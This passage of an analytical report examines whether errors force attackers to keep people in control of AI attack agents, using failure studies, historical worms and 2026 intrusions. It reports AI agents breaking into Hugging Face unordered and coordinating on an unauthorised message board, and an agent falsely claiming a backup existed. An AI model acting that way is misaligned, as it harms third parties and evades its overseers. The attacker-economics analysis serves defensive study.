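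The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) uses a stricter standard, 80% success. In November 2025, it estimated that the 80% horizon on its security tasks was doubling every eight months, and by February 2026 it had shortened the estimate to 4.7 months. Claude Sonnet 4.5, released in September 2025, had an 80% horizon of 16 minutes. By May, Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 were solving nearly all of the longest tasks, which take an expert 8 to 12 hours, so AISI could no longer determine the task length at which their success rates would start to drop. Without its limit of 2.5 million tokens per task, it could not calculate a horizon.

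Only six of AISI's tasks take an expert eight hours or more, and the tasks test separate skills in self-contained settings. Mythos Preview had a perfect record on those six but not on The Last Ones, a range with a longer chain of steps. Some of that gap may come from errors adding up along the chain, although the range also required planning that the separate tasks did not.

Attackers who can't use the leading companies' models can use open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. AISI estimated in July 2026 that the best open-weight model trailed the leading models by four to seven months on security tasks. The gap had been six to ten months for the open-weight models of 2025.

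### Why long runs fail

Time horizons show that agents fail more often on longer tasks, but they don't show what goes wrong. *What Makes a Good LLM Agent for Real-world Penetration Testing?* (Deng, Liu and colleagues, 2026) examines 200 failed runs from five penetration-testing systems. Two researchers sorted the failures independently and then settled their disagreements.

| What went wrong | Share of failed runs |
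|---|---|
| The agent lacked a tool or used the wrong command | 26% |
| It forgot something it had found earlier | 18% |
| It misread a tool's output or lacked knowledge | 16% |
| It committed too early to one approach | 16% |
| It kept searching without acting on what it found | 12% |
| It completed separate stages but failed to connect them | 12% |

Problems with tools, output and knowledge made up 42% of the failures, and better tools and documentation could fix them. The other 58% were failures of memory and planning. Better tooling would have fixed 68% of the failures on web challenges that took one to three steps, but only 21% on a practice company network where an attack took five to ten steps.

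Deng and colleagues say the planning failures happened because the agents could not tell whether a path needed 3 more steps or 30. Some kept working on a dead end and missed an easier way in, while others kept exploring after they had found enough to act. The agents also became more likely to forget things as the run produced more text. In a separate test, a model's accuracy fell from 94% to 78% when its working memory was 60% full, and to 61% at 80% full.

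These failures don't fit the assumption that each step fails independently. An agent that has forgotten a password will fail at every later step that needs it, and an agent stuck on a dead end will waste its remaining attempts there. A supervisor could often rescue the run with one remark, for example by telling the agent that it already has the password. That takes much less work than checking all the agent's findings, but somebody has to notice that the run is stuck.

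Deng and colleagues argue that these weaknesses largely persist whichever model the agent uses. But their own results show that the weaknesses are not permanent. An agent they redesigned took over four of the practice network's five machines, while earlier systems had taken over two at most. The GPT-6 models' long, unaided runs on Zero Energy also suggest that lost context and poor planning limit these models much less than they limited the models in the study, the oldest of which was GPT-4o.

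### Several routes, and steps that nobody can undo

The *p*ⁿ formula describes a single chain, but an intruder often has several ways to reach the next stage. Suppose an intrusion has five stages and each route has a 50% chance of working. With one route per stage, the agent gets through all five about 3% of the time. With three independent routes per stage, its chance of passing each stage rises to 87.5%, and its chance of passing all five rises to 51%. Most of the routes it tries may still fail, as many did in the Hugging Face intrusion of July 2026.

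Alternatives help only if the agent abandons a failing route in time to try another, and many of the agents in the penetration-testing study didn't. The routes also have to fail for different reasons. Three stolen passwords are little better than one if the company has just made everyone choose a new password. Even one stage without an alternative can lower the overall chance of success, from 51% to 29% in the same five-stage example.

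Recovery and alternative routes both depend on the agent surviving its failures. Some mistakes end the operation, for example by alerting defenders who then shut the intruder out, or by destroying the data the intruder came for. Suppose an agent notices every failure and retries until it succeeds, but a share *c* of its failed attempts ends the operation. Then

success per step = *p* / (*p* + (1 − *p*) × *c*)

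The table applies this to an operation of 20 steps.

| Share of failed attempts that end the operation | Agent that succeeds in 50% of attempts | Agent that succeeds in 95% of attempts |
|---|---|---|
| None | 100% | 100% |
| 2% | 67% | 98% |
| 10% | 15% | 90% |
| All | about one in a million | 36% |

When failures do no lasting harm, the clumsy agent is as likely to finish as the good one, but it needs about 40 attempts instead of 21. When one failed attempt in ten is fatal, the good agent is six times as likely to finish as the clumsy one. The bottom row repeats the simple formula's result of 36% for 20 steps.

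Often, most of the risk of failure lies in a few steps. If the agent can safely retry 18 of the 20 steps but gets only one chance at each of the other two, the simple formula applies only to those two. If each has a 95% chance of success, the agent finishes about 90% of the time. To improve those odds, an attacker needs better decisions at those two steps, from either a better model or a person who can recognise a mistake before the agent makes it. Supervising the other 18 would save some time but would not make the operation more likely to succeed.

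## What a mistake costs the attacker

Some failed attempts waste only a little of an attacker's computing time, while others ruin the whole operation. Errors can force attackers to keep people involved only if the resulting losses are large enough.

The mildest consequence of a mistake is wasted effort, as when an agent spends an hour on a password that never existed. A mistake can also alert the defenders, which often leads to the loss of access, although defenders sometimes notice an intrusion and do nothing. An agent can also lose access without anyone noticing the attack, for example by crashing the machine it was using. An attacker can keep access and still lose what they were after, perhaps by corrupting the data they meant to sell. An attack can also do damage beyond its intended target and provoke police forces or governments that would otherwise have ignored it.

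### When a doubtful target is worth trying

In *Why do Nigerian Scammers Say They are from Nigeria?*, Herley (2012) analysed how wasted effort limits attackers. Only some targets bring in money, and the attacker can't be sure which before trying. Herley calls an attack on a worthless target a false positive, even if no tool reported the target as promising. Too many false positives make the attacks unprofitable.

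An attempt pays on average if

chance that the target is worthwhile > cost of an attempt / gain from a success

The gain here is before subtracting the cost. (Herley subtracts the cost first and writes the equivalent threshold as *C*/(*G* + *C*).) The table applies the rule to illustrative figures.

| Cost of an attempt | Chance needed if a success brings in $2,000 | Gain needed if the chance is 1% |
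|---|---|---|
| $20 | more than 1% | more than $2,000 |
| 20 cents | more than 0.01% | more than $20 |

When attempts become a hundred times cheaper, a criminal can profitably make attempts that are a hundred times less likely to succeed, or go after targets with a hundredth of the money. A small shop that wasn't worth an evening of a skilled intruder's time may be worth a 20-cent attempt.

Cheap attempts also protect the attacker from bad luck. Herley considers an attacker who pays $20 per attempt, has $10,000 to spend and finds a victim once in a thousand attempts. Even if the attacks are profitable on average, the attacker has a 60% chance of running out of money before finding the first victim. At 20 cents per attempt, the same budget pays for 50,000 attempts, and the attacker is almost certain to find a victim.

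But the main expense often comes after the attempt. Herley points out that few programs output cash, and that emptying bank accounts requires recruiting and managing people to move the money. In the Nigerian email scam he analyzes, sending the first email costs almost nothing, but the scammer then has to correspond at length with everyone who replies. A ridiculous story about West African millions puts off nearly all the people who would see through the scam later, so the scammer spends time mainly on the most gullible.

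An agent that falsely reports successes creates the same kind of expense. Suppose it makes 1,000 attempts at 20 cents each and reports ten successes, but only one is real and brings in $2,000. If a person spends $100 worth of time pursuing each report, the criminal pays $1,200 and makes an $800 profit. If the agent reports 20 successes and still only one is real, the criminal pays $2,200 and loses $200, even though running the agent still costs only $200.

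Herley suggests that defenders could add plausible but worthless targets to waste attackers' effort. In one of his examples, a successful attack gains nine times the cost of an attempt, and the attacker can pick the better of two targets 90% of the time. When one target in ten is worthwhile, the attacker does best by attacking 82% of the worthwhile ones. When only one in a hundred is worthwhile, that figure drops to 34%, because the attacker can only profitably attack the most promising targets. The number of victims falls by a factor of 24. But if attempts were a hundred times cheaper, attacking everyone would be profitable even at the lower density. Decoys that only waste effort therefore become less useful as agents get cheaper, while decoys that raise an alarm can still seriously harm the attacker.

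Herley assumes that the risk of arrest is negligible and that costs are the main limit on attacks. For an attacker with more to lose, a failure can cost far more than the attempt itself. Suppose a spy has access worth $1 million, would gain $100,000 from a successful attempt, and loses the access in one of every hundred failed attempts. Each failure then costs an average of $10,000 in lost access. An attempt is worthwhile only if its chance of success is at least about 9%, whether the agent costs $20 or 20 cents per attempt.

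### Worms that ran without anyone in control

Attackers released worms, which are programs that copy themselves from one computer to another without a person choosing each target, long before they could make such programs reliable. Worms follow fixed instructions, so they are automated rather than autonomous in Mayoral-Vilches's sense, but they show that people will let an attack run unattended even when they have badly misjudged what it will do.

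Robert Tappan Morris, a Cornell graduate student, released a worm on 2 November 1988. According to *United States v. Morris* (1991), the Second Circuit's judgment in his appeal, he wanted it to spread widely without attracting attention. Multiple copies would slow a computer down and reveal the worm, so each copy was supposed to check whether a computer was already infected. Morris worried that defenders would fake a "yes" to keep the worm out, so he made it copy itself anyway after every seventh "yes", but he underestimated how often it would return to the same computers.

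Copies of the worm piled up until machines slowed down or crashed. Spafford recounts in *A Failure to Learn from the Past* that staff at the University of California, Berkeley, noticed an unusual load shortly after the worm arrived that evening. By early the next morning, they had published interim measures to stop it. The worm affected an estimated 3,000 to 6,000 machines, or 5 to 10% of the internet. Spafford thinks the one-in-seven rule was probably the main cause of the overload, although copies also delayed shutting down when they found another copy. The worm also left strange files and log messages, so someone would probably have found it eventually even without the overload.

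Other failures did Morris no harm. The University of Pennsylvania's logs recorded 210 attempts in 12 hours against machines that the worm could not infect, and the worm kept spreading elsewhere.

Morris soon realised that the worm was spreading too fast, but he had no way to stop it. Orman notes in *The Morris Worm* (2003) that the worm had no central point of control and could not trace its own progress. A friend at Harvard posted an anonymous warning with instructions for stopping it, but the worm had overloaded the network, which delayed the message for more than a day.

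It also had legal consequences. Morris was convicted under a law that required a loss of at least $1,000. Dealing with the worm cost individual sites between $200 and more than $53,000. The Second Circuit held that he didn't need to have intended the damage. He received three years of probation, 400 hours of community service and a fine of $10,050.

WannaCry, a worm that encrypted victims' files and demanded payment, spread around the world in May 2017. It was supposed to create a separate Bitcoin address for each victim, but a bug made it use the same three addresses for everyone, so the attackers could not tell which victims had paid, as SecurityWeek's *WannaCry Ransomware Creators Make Rookie Mistake* explains. They soon released a corrected version, but most infections came from the faulty one. Check Point Research's *WannaCry Paid Time Off* notes a lack of reports of anyone getting their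 files back, which gave other victims little reason to pay.

The attackers withdrew about $145,000, according to Tom's Hardware's *WannaCry Attackers Empty Their Bitcoin Wallets With Roughly $145,000 Inside*. The worm had infected at least 300,000 computers, so they made about 48 cents per machine. We can't tell how much more they would have made without the bug. WannaCry also contacted a web address before infecting a machine and stopped if it got an answer. A researcher registered the address, which prevented many infections. The lost key in JADEPUFFER, a 2026 attack, is another error that endangered the payoff after a successful break-in.

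NotPetya, which followed in June 2017, also demanded a ransom that could not restore anyone's files, but its demand was a deception. Its makers, a Russian state group known as Sandworm, wanted to destroy data in Ukraine. They hid it in an update to Ukrainian accounting software, and it spread by itself to organisations in 65 countries, according to Maschmeyer's *The Subversive Trilemma*. Its victims included the Russian state oil company Rosneft. The Danish shipping company Maersk spent roughly $300 million on recovery, according to the Council on Foreign Relations' *Cyber Week Review* (2018).

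The White House called the NotPetya attack "reckless and indiscriminate" and promised international consequences. The United States imposed sanctions and later charged six Russian military intelligence officers. Forensic analysts inferred from the code and the course of the attack that Sandworm had underestimated how far NotPetya would spread, but nobody outside the group knows what its leaders expected.

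People wrote the mistakes into all three worms, so keeping people involved doesn't guarantee that an attack will go as planned. Each copy then repeated its worm's mistake on every machine it reached. An attack agent can detect an unexpected result and adjust, which a worm can't do, but agents that run on the same model and instructions may still share an error.

### How crashes exposed the BlueKeep attacks

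BlueKeep was a flaw in the remote-desktop service of older Windows versions. Microsoft patched it in May 2019, and in September Metasploit released a module that attacked unpatched machines. The module was unstable, and Microsoft's *The new CVE 2019-0708 RDP exploit attacks explained* (2019) reports that crashes of the remote-desktop service rose from 10 to 100 a day, starting on the day of the module's release.

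Kevin Beaumont, the researcher who later criticised Anthropic's report on GTG-1002, ran a worldwide network of decoy computers to detect BlueKeep attacks. The decoys began to crash on 23 October, and SC Magazine reports that all but one crashed over the following weeks. According to Tech Monitor, he understood why only on 2 November, after a problem with his cloud bill led him to check the logs. He sent a crash record to Marcus Hutchins at the security company Kryptos Logic, whose analysis, *BlueKeep (CVE 2019-0708) exploitation spotted in the wild* (2019), linked the crashes to an attempt at mass exploitation.

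The attackers wanted to mine cryptocurrency on the machines, so each crash lost them access as well as risking discovery. They were people scanning the internet for vulnerable machines rather than using a worm, so we can learn little about autonomy from this case. It does show that a failed attempt can reveal an attack that might otherwise have gone unnoticed, since Microsoft warned that BlueKeep attacks could succeed without leaving obvious traces.

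Even so, Beaumont didn't discover the cause until ten days after the first crash, although he had built the decoys to catch this kind of attack. The owner of an ordinary old computer might have restarted it without investigating. Errors are probably also less dangerous to attackers than known cases suggest, because researchers are more likely to learn about errors that crash machines than about errors that nobody notices.

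### Which errors three kinds of attacker can tolerate

How much an error matters can depend heavily on the attacker. The table compares a criminal who tries many weak targets, a spy who must stay hidden for months, and a state that plans sabotage but wants to limit the political consequences.

| Loss | Criminal | Spy | State planning sabotage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wasted effort | Tolerable while attempts are cheap | Usually tolerable | Tolerable if there is time to prepare |
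| Discovery | Usually costs one target | Can end the operation | Serious before the sabotage, often expected afterwards |
| Loss of access | Another victim can replace it | May take months to regain | May waste years of preparation |
| Loss of payoff | Serious if it affects every victim | Serious if the documents are false or missing | Serious, because there may be only one chance |
| Damage beyond the target | Tolerable until it attracts a determined response | Serious, because it attracts attention | Serious if it brings sanctions or retaliation |

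The criminal can accept most false negatives, because a missed flaw at one company matters little when many other companies remain. The criminal can also tolerate an agent stopping early or crashing a victim's machine if this happens on only some targets. Invented findings are more of a nuisance the more human work they cause. The criminal can't tolerate errors that disrupt payment collection from all victims, as WannaCry's payment bug did, or that cause so much damage that governments pursue the attackers.

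A spy can also tolerate some false negatives. If the agent overlooks one useful document, it may find another later if it still has access. But a wrong action on the target's network can alert the defenders. Maschmeyer explains in a Lawfare article that victims who discover an intruder can cancel the stolen passwords, repair the flaws and remove the malicious software. A spy therefore has more reason than a criminal to have someone review actions that could attract attention. Fabricated documents are also dangerous, because a government may act on them. An analyst can check them without touching the target's network, so this error requires human work but not necessarily an approval point during the intrusion.

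Sustained activity can expose spies, as errors can. Anthropic detected GTG-1002 this way, and an agent that makes thousands of harmless retries generates more activity than one that succeeds on its first attempt.

How much an error harms a saboteur depends heavily on when it happens. In December 2015, an attack that Maschmeyer attributes to Sandworm cut off power to 230,000 people in Ukraine for up to six hours. The affected companies had discovered the intrusion months earlier, but none had acted on it. If they had responded, they would probably have ended the operation.

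The second attack, in December 2016, was meant to be more destructive. Sandworm had spent a total of 31 months learning about the grid and developing its tools. The attack caused a blackout in part of Kyiv, but the group had overlooked that the control system reversed network addresses, so its commands went to the wrong addresses and the more damaging part of the attack failed. Staff restored power within 75 minutes. People with years to prepare had made a small error at a step they could not retry. Human approval would have helped only if the approver had known about the reversed addresses.

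Maschmeyer argues that this kind of sabotage involves a trade-off between speed, intensity and control over the effects. NotPetya took about six months to prepare and caused enormous damage, but Sandworm lost control of it. For BadRabbit, a related attack in October 2017, the group made the encryption reversible and, to limit the program's spread, relied on victims to install it. BadRabbit took twelve months to prepare and reached only about 200 targets, with little effect. Sandworm evidently wanted to avoid uncontrolled spread, but its control was still poor, since 65% of BadRabbit's victims were in Russia.

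The trade-off is plausible, but Maschmeyer's evidence comes from five Russian operations against one country. He also judges success by whether an operation advanced Russia's political goals or shifted the balance of power, which is a demanding standard for any single attack. Even careful targeting doesn't guarantee control. Stuxnet, a worm aimed at one industrial plant in Iran, spread to more than 100,000 computers in India, Indonesia and elsewhere, according to War on the Rocks.

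A reply in Lawfare argues that the trade-off applies to criminals and spies too. Its example is Vladimir Levin, who had to balance speed, intensity and control when he broke into Citibank in 1994 to steal $10 million. Criminals do face this trade-off, but a criminal who attacks many small victims can give up control over each intrusion more easily than a saboteur who needs a particular effect at a particular time. Attack agents may also weaken the trade-off by learning about unfamiliar systems faster than people can, although that won't help if they misunderstand those systems, as Sandworm did.

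### Whether speed makes discovery matter less

Discovery hurts an attacker only if the defenders respond before the attacker has finished. Beaumont needed ten days to understand the BlueKeep crashes. On AISI's Zero Energy range, the median GPT-6.2 Astra run took 15.4 hours. If a company took ten days to investigate an alarm, an agent as fast as Astra could set off alarms throughout the intrusion and still finish. This comparison favours the attacker because nobody was responding to incidents on the range.

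Speed mainly helps attackers whose payoff comes quickly. A criminal who copies a customer database in one night may not care if the company finds out the next morning. A saboteur can also accept discovery once the damage is done. A spy who wants to read a ministry's mail for a year gains much less from a fast break-in, because discovery at any point would end the access.

Speed can also make errors more harmful to the attacker. Morris noticed his mistake within hours, but by then the worm had spread too far for him to stop it. If agents attack hundreds of companies at once, their operator may learn about a shared error only after it has ruined all the attacks. Attacking a few companies first would reveal some of these errors before they affected the other attacks, but it would also give defenders more warning.

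Defenders can respond to faster attacks by automating their own work. In early September 2019, weeks before the attacks on Beaumont's decoys, Microsoft deployed software to detect the BlueKeep module's behaviour, so customers who used it had protection before Beaumont understood the crashes. Once the researcher had registered WannaCry's web address, it stopped infections without anyone handling each one. SecurityWeek reported more than 300,000 such infections in 24 hours, including repeated infections of the same machines. That defence depended on a peculiarity of the worm, and a version without that peculiarity soon appeared.

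Neither case measures how quickly automated defences can stop an attack agent that changes its behaviour. Defensive software also makes mistakes, and disconnecting a machine because of a false alarm can interrupt legitimate work, so automatic disconnection makes most sense for reliable alarms, such as those from decoys. Attackers gain the most from speed when the signs of an intrusion are ambiguous and a person has to investigate before taking a machine offline.

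## How much was delegated in the attacks of 2026

GTG-1002 was a single campaign, and few people outside Anthropic have seen its records. In 2026, other organisations described intrusions in which language models did some or all of the work, so we can now compare how different attackers divided the work between people and models, and which errors hindered them.

Most of these accounts come from companies that sell protection against such attacks and get publicity when they announce a "first". These companies also mostly see the victim's side, where a command looks the same whether an agent sent it or a person copied it from a chat window. As a result, it's often clearer what happened than whether an agent or a person decided to do it.

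| Case | Who chose the target | Who chose the steps | Evidence for who did what |
|---|---|---|---|
| FortiGate firewalls, January and February 2026 | A person, who scanned for any weak device | A person, following a model's plans | Good: the attacker's own files |
| 3AM ransomware, September 2026 | Presumably a person | Probably a person for new tasks and a model for retries | Weak: the timing and style of commands |
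| A company's cloud account, November 2025 | Unknown | Unknown, but a model probably wrote some of the code | Weak: traces in the victim's logs |
| JADEPUFFER, June 2026 | A person | An agent | Fairly good for the agent, weaker for the person |
| Hugging Face, July 2026 | Agents | Agents | Strong: the agents' own records and outside investigators |
| An agent that Symantec captured, summer 2026 | An agent, by design | An agent, by design | Good for the design, none for the results |

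This list probably overrepresents careless attackers. The FortiGate attacker left working files on a public server, and JADEPUFFER passed through a machine that a security company was watching. An operator who avoided such mistakes would be harder to study, so these cases may make attack agents look more error-prone than they are.

### A person following a model's plans

The campaign with the most known victims was among the least autonomous. According to *AI-augmented threat actor accesses FortiGate devices at scale*, by Amazon's cloud-computing business, AWS, a Russian-speaking attacker got into more than 600 FortiGate firewalls in over 55 countries between 11 January and 18 February 2026. These devices control the traffic between a company's network and the internet. AWS believes the attacker was one person or a small group looking for money.

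The attacker relied on weak passwords rather than flaws in the devices. A language model wrote much of the software and the attack plans, which included step-by-step instructions, expected success rates and time estimates. The attacker asked a second model for help inside victims' networks. In one case they gave it a complete map of the victim's systems, including working passwords, and asked how to get into the systems they had not yet reached. On Mayoral-Vilches's scale, this is roughly level 2, where a model suggests steps and a person carries them out.

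The model's commands were technically accurate, but its plans often didn't fit the target. According to the attacker's notes, attempts repeatedly failed because the owner had already fixed a flaw, had closed a connection, or used an operating system that the flaw didn't affect. The attacker, whose skill AWS rates as low to medium, couldn't work out why an attempt had failed or improvise another, and moved on to easier victims instead.

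The attacker lost little by giving up on a difficult target, because there were hundreds of others. The attacker stole complete password databases from several organisations and looked for backups, which criminals often do before they encrypt a victim's data. But AWS didn't report any encryption or payment, so we don't know whether the campaign made money.

This attacker mostly couldn't correct the model's errors, because they knew less about the work than the model did. The argument that errors keep people in the loop depends on those people being able to correct them. An attacker who can't has little reason to wait for highly reliable agents, since even a mediocre agent that reads error messages and tries again might do better than they can.

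AWS could describe all this because the attacker had stored plans, notes and victims' data unencrypted on a public server. An attacker's own record of failures is much better evidence than traces on victims' machines. However, AWS published only a summary and didn't say how many devices the attacker tried, so we can't calculate a success rate. Some of the 600 devices belonged to the same organisation.

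### Retries that came within two minutes

A person had to deal with failed steps in the FortiGate campaign, but a model may have done so in an attack on British schools. The ransomware group 3AM encrypts victims' data and demands payment for the key. In *3AM Hits European Schools*, an analysis published by the security company Bitdefender in November 2026, Baciu describes how one of the group's affiliates broke into a school's network and used it to reach others.

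On 13 September, one of the attacker's commands failed. The attacker ran it again unchanged 41 seconds later, changed one detail 49 seconds after that, and completely rewrote it for a different tool after another 47 seconds. A person would normally need much longer to write a new version than to change one detail, but across nine retries the delay was between 40 and 101 seconds, however large the change. Earlier that day, simpler commands had come two to sixteen minutes apart.

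Based on the timing, Baciu thinks that a person read the results and chose the next task, while a model handled the retries. Bitdefender had no access to the attacker's computer and can't rule out that a person copied every error message to a model and pasted back the answer. Forty seconds is long enough to do that. The JADEPUFFER agent, by comparison, typically made its next move after 10 to 20 seconds while repairing a failed login. A person with a collection of prepared scripts might also be able to replace a command that quickly.

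Other signs that the attacker used a model are slightly more specific. The attacker numbered the revisions of the same script, and one request to the school's backup software used connection details and a login method that don't match the manufacturer's documentation. Models often make this kind of mistake when they write from memory. It's also easy to correct, because the software normally rejects such a request at once.

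The attacker used retries to connect the schools' separate account directories, so that accounts from one network could log in to another. Such a connection fails if any detail is wrong on either side. Baciu suggests a model is well suited to this work because it can read each error and try again. Defenders can also notice these connections relatively easily, because organisations rarely create them and can set an alarm for new ones.

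If Baciu is right, the model's errors took up little of the person's time. But the person still had to choose a task every few minutes, so they could have run only a few intrusions at once. GTG-1002's operators, by contrast, made perhaps four to six decisions in an entire campaign.

### Invented accounts in a cloud intrusion

Sysdig, which sells cloud security software, observed an attack on 28 November 2025 in which the intruder seems to have relied on invented information. Brucato and Clark published their analysis, *AI-assisted cloud intrusion achieves admin access in 8 minutes*, in February 2026. The intruder found login details that the victim had left in public storage, had administrator rights eight minutes later, and eventually used 19 different identities in the victim's Amazon cloud account.

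Some of the errors were wrong guesses that the intruder could correct immediately. One account's name suggested administrator rights it didn't have, so the intruder tried others until one worked. Later, the intruder tried five times to rent a very powerful computer at the victim's expense, but the cloud service had none available, so the intruder settled for a smaller one at $32.77 an hour.

The invented details also caused failures. The intruder tried to enter several cloud accounts that didn't belong to the victim, including two whose numbers were just the digits in ascending or descending order. A third number may belong to a real customer elsewhere. A script for training an AI model also tried to download software from a collection under Anthropic's name that has never existed. The script would have continued after the download failed, but the training program it had to start next would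 have been missing.

Brucato and Clark consider both inventions typical of a language model. A person might also type 123456789012 as a placeholder and forget to replace it, but that explanation fits the nonexistent software collection less well. The intruder also produced code quickly, commented it thoroughly, and labelled a session "claude-session". Together, these signs make it likely that a model wrote much of the code. Brucato and Clark suspect that the model also chose the steps, but the evidence for that is weaker.

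The invented account numbers led only to a few rejected requests for the intruder. They could have exposed the attack if the victim had been watching for them, because a request for an account numbered 123456789012, like the use of a decoy password, can be a fairly reliable sign of an intruder. The victim's access records helped Sysdig to recognise the work of a model, but Brucato and Clark don't say that the invented numbers led to the discovery of the attack.

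The intruder shut down the rented computer after five minutes, and nobody knows why. Someone also revoked the intruder's access before the intruder had installed one of the prepared back doors. We therefore can't tell whether the missing training software would have mattered, or whether the intruder wanted to train a model. They may have planned to sell the computing power.

### What JADEPUFFER corrected and what it missed

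Sysdig has much better evidence of an agent's involvement in an attack in late June 2026. *JADEPUFFER* (Clark, 2026) describes what the company considers the first ransomware attack that an agent ran from break-in to ransom note. JADEPUFFER is Sysdig's name for the operator.

The agent entered a server that ran Langflow, a free tool for building applications on language models. It searched the server for passwords and then attacked its real target, a separate database server. There it encrypted 1,342 configuration records, deleted the originals, left a ransom note and then deleted whole databases. Sysdig captured more than 600 different sets of instructions, many with the model's comments on what it was doing and why.

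People did most of their work before the attack. Clark said in CyberScoop's *Sysdig clocks first documented case of agentic ransomware* that a person had set up the operation, provided its servers and chosen the victim. The agent also used a database administrator's password that it hadn't found on the victim's systems. Clark told CyberScoop that this pointed to an earlier break-in, although according to Sysdig's report the password's origin is unknown.

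Sysdig saw no sign of a person correcting the agent during the attack. But it couldn't see the operator's instructions to the agent or identify the model, according to *Перша автономна атака ШІ програми-вимагача потребувала контролю людини* (Сизов, 2026), a Ukrainian version of a TechCrunch article. The article also notes that needing a person to pick each victim and obtain a password for it limits how many attacks the operator can run.

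The agent's best-documented correction began when it couldn't log in to an administrator account it had created. Twelve seconds later, it tested two possible explanations at once. It replaced the account with a correctly made one 31 seconds after the failed login and logged in 11 seconds after that. It dealt with other errors less successfully.

| What went wrong | How the agent could find out | What it did |
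|---|---|---|
| It couldn't log in to its new account | The server refused the login | Fixed the cause in 31 seconds |
| A storage server replied in an unexpected format | Its program couldn't read the reply | Used the right format on the next attempt |
| A server rejected a forged login token | The server returned an error | Switched to other methods |
| It failed to delete a database | The database was still there | Removed the obstacle and tried again |
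| It didn't save the encryption key | Trying to restore the data | Nothing |
| The payment address may have belonged to someone else | No money would arrive | Nothing |
| It claimed to have a backup of the data it was deleting | Opening the backup | Nothing that Sysdig could find |

The agent corrected only the errors that blocked the attack. It could have checked whether the encryption key was available by restoring one record before deleting the originals, and whether there was a backup by trying to open it. As far as anyone knows, it ran neither test, because the attack didn't require it to. The payment address was harder to check, because an agent can't easily find out who controls an address it has remembered or invented.

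Clark considers the key lost because the agent's program displayed it once but never saved or sent it. That is probably right, but Sysdig couldn't see the operator's side. If the operator kept a log of everything the agent read, the key may still be in it.

The address in the ransom note appears as an example throughout Bitcoin's developer documentation. It has also received about 46 bitcoins in 737 transactions, and every deposit was moved on immediately. Clark offers two explanations. The model may have reproduced the address from its training data, in which case any payments go to a stranger, or the operator may control the address and have given it to the agent. The first seems likelier, because it would be a remarkable coincidence if the operator owned the standard example. Sysdig couldn't confirm either explanation.

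Insurance Journal's *Viewpoint* (2026) argues that the attack was bound to fail as extortion, even if the victim had followed every instruction. The victim certainly had little hope of getting the data back, but might have paid before finding that out, and the money would have reached the operator if they did control the address. Later victims would probably have been less willing to pay once they learned that payment was unlikely to recover their data, as happened with WannaCry.

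These errors are the best support in any of the 2026 cases for keeping a person involved. A competent reviewer who read the encryption step before it ran could have noticed the missing key within a minute or two. Checking that one step could have saved the payoff, while checking the other 600 sets of instructions would have achieved little. However, this operator may not have been skilled enough to catch the error. Scholes (2026) reports in *The “first” fully agentic ransomware is here, but we aren’t panicking (yet)* that Aaron Walton of the security company Expel thought the missing key made the operator look distinctly unskilled.

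### How the missing key was fixed

JADEPUFFER returned to the same Langflow server in July. *JADEPUFFER evolves* (Clark, 2026) links the two attacks through the email address in their ransom notes. This time the agent brought a purpose-built encryption program, aimed especially at the files of trained AI models.

The new program locks each encryption key so that the holder of a second, private key can recover it. The operator could therefore restore a victim's data in exchange for payment. The ransom note no longer contains a Bitcoin address, and victims must write for payment instructions. The program can do a trial run that encrypts nothing. After the actual encryption, the agent's script counted the encrypted files to check that the program had worked.

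The operator had repaired the mistakes that the agent missed in June. Nobody outside the operation knows how the operator learned of them. They may have noticed that they had no key to sell, or they may have read Sysdig's report, which listed the mistakes before they came back. The correction took weeks rather than seconds, but it now applies to every later victim. An attacker doesn't need an agent that notices all its own errors if a person can correct the software between attacks.

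The agent still recovered from errors within the attack. It found that the encryption program had not arrived on the server and looked for another way to deliver it. It wrote six scripts in less than five and a half minutes, each correcting a fault in the previous one.

Neither the agent nor the operator seems to have realised, or cared, that Sysdig was watching the server. The server may well have been a decoy, since Clark mentions that the agent read and acted on text somebody had planted there for intruders, and describes one stolen file as sitting inside a "jail". Sysdig found JADEPUFFER's new program because JADEPUFFER returned, and it published the details that other defenders need to recognise the program. No antivirus product had detected it until then. As with the missing key, the agent would have found no sign on the server that it was making a mistake.

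Sysdig's evidence is strongest for what the agent did on the Langflow server, which Sysdig was watching. Sysdig reconstructed the attack on the database server from the instructions it captured. These show what the agent attempted and often how it reacted, but they are less direct evidence of the damage.

### An intrusion that nobody ordered

Unlike in the cases so far, nobody wanted the intrusion at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. In July 2026, OpenAI was testing how well its models could find and exploit security flaws, and had switched off some of their safeguards to measure their full abilities. Some of the agents inferred that Hugging Face might have material that would help them with the test, and broke in to get it.

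OpenAI's staff chose the test, and the agents chose the victim and every step of the attack. Most of the agents ran on an unreleased research model that OpenAI had trained to be persistent and to work with other agents. The rest ran on GPT-5.6 Sol.

The intrusion involved about 17,600 recorded actions over four and a half days. At ten seconds each, approving them would have taken a person 49 hours. The agents ran commands on 41 of Hugging Face's production machines and copied four private collections of source code. They went from controlling one machine to having administrator rights over several groups of servers in under 13 hours.

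Many attempts failed. One agent got into a Hugging Face machine but could not get wider access. Another proposed a change to the company's source code that was never included in released software. In a separate attack on OpenAI's own systems, agents replaced trusted software with their own version, but OpenAI found no evidence that any machine ran it.

None of these failures ended the intrusion, partly because the agents shared what they learned. Greenblatt (2026), in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, reports that about 1,200 agents used a message board that OpenAI had never authorised. When one agent obtained working login details or found a new method, others could use it. Agents also checked that some login details worked before posting them, and repeated each other's methods in separate runs. They therefore did some of the work that a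 human supervisor might do, such as checking results and remembering what earlier runs had found.

With that many agents, each one can be quite unreliable. If 1,200 agents each had a 1% chance of finding a way forward, on average 12 would find one, and a single success could help all the others. But an attacker copying this would have to pay for the agents. At $168 each, the cost of a median GPT-6.2 Astra run on AISI's Zero Energy range, 1,200 runs would cost about $200,000. The true figure could be very different, but a government could easily afford that much, while most criminals would hesitate to spend it on one target.

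The agents made their most conspicuous mistake on 4 July, before they reached Hugging Face, when they used one of OpenAI's internal services so heavily that it stopped working. Investigators found that agents had taken control of the service. The investigators then shut it down and cancelled the agents' login details. This delayed the agents by only a few days, because OpenAI resumed its security tests on 7 July and agents had reached the internet by the next day.

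OpenAI had an even earlier warning on 27 June, when its monitoring software raised an alarm about agents scanning the internal network. Staff traced the activity to the test and decided they didn't need to stop it. Most companies would treat an outside intruder who controlled an internal service as an emergency, so this case is a poor guide to how much easily noticed mistakes would hurt a real attacker.

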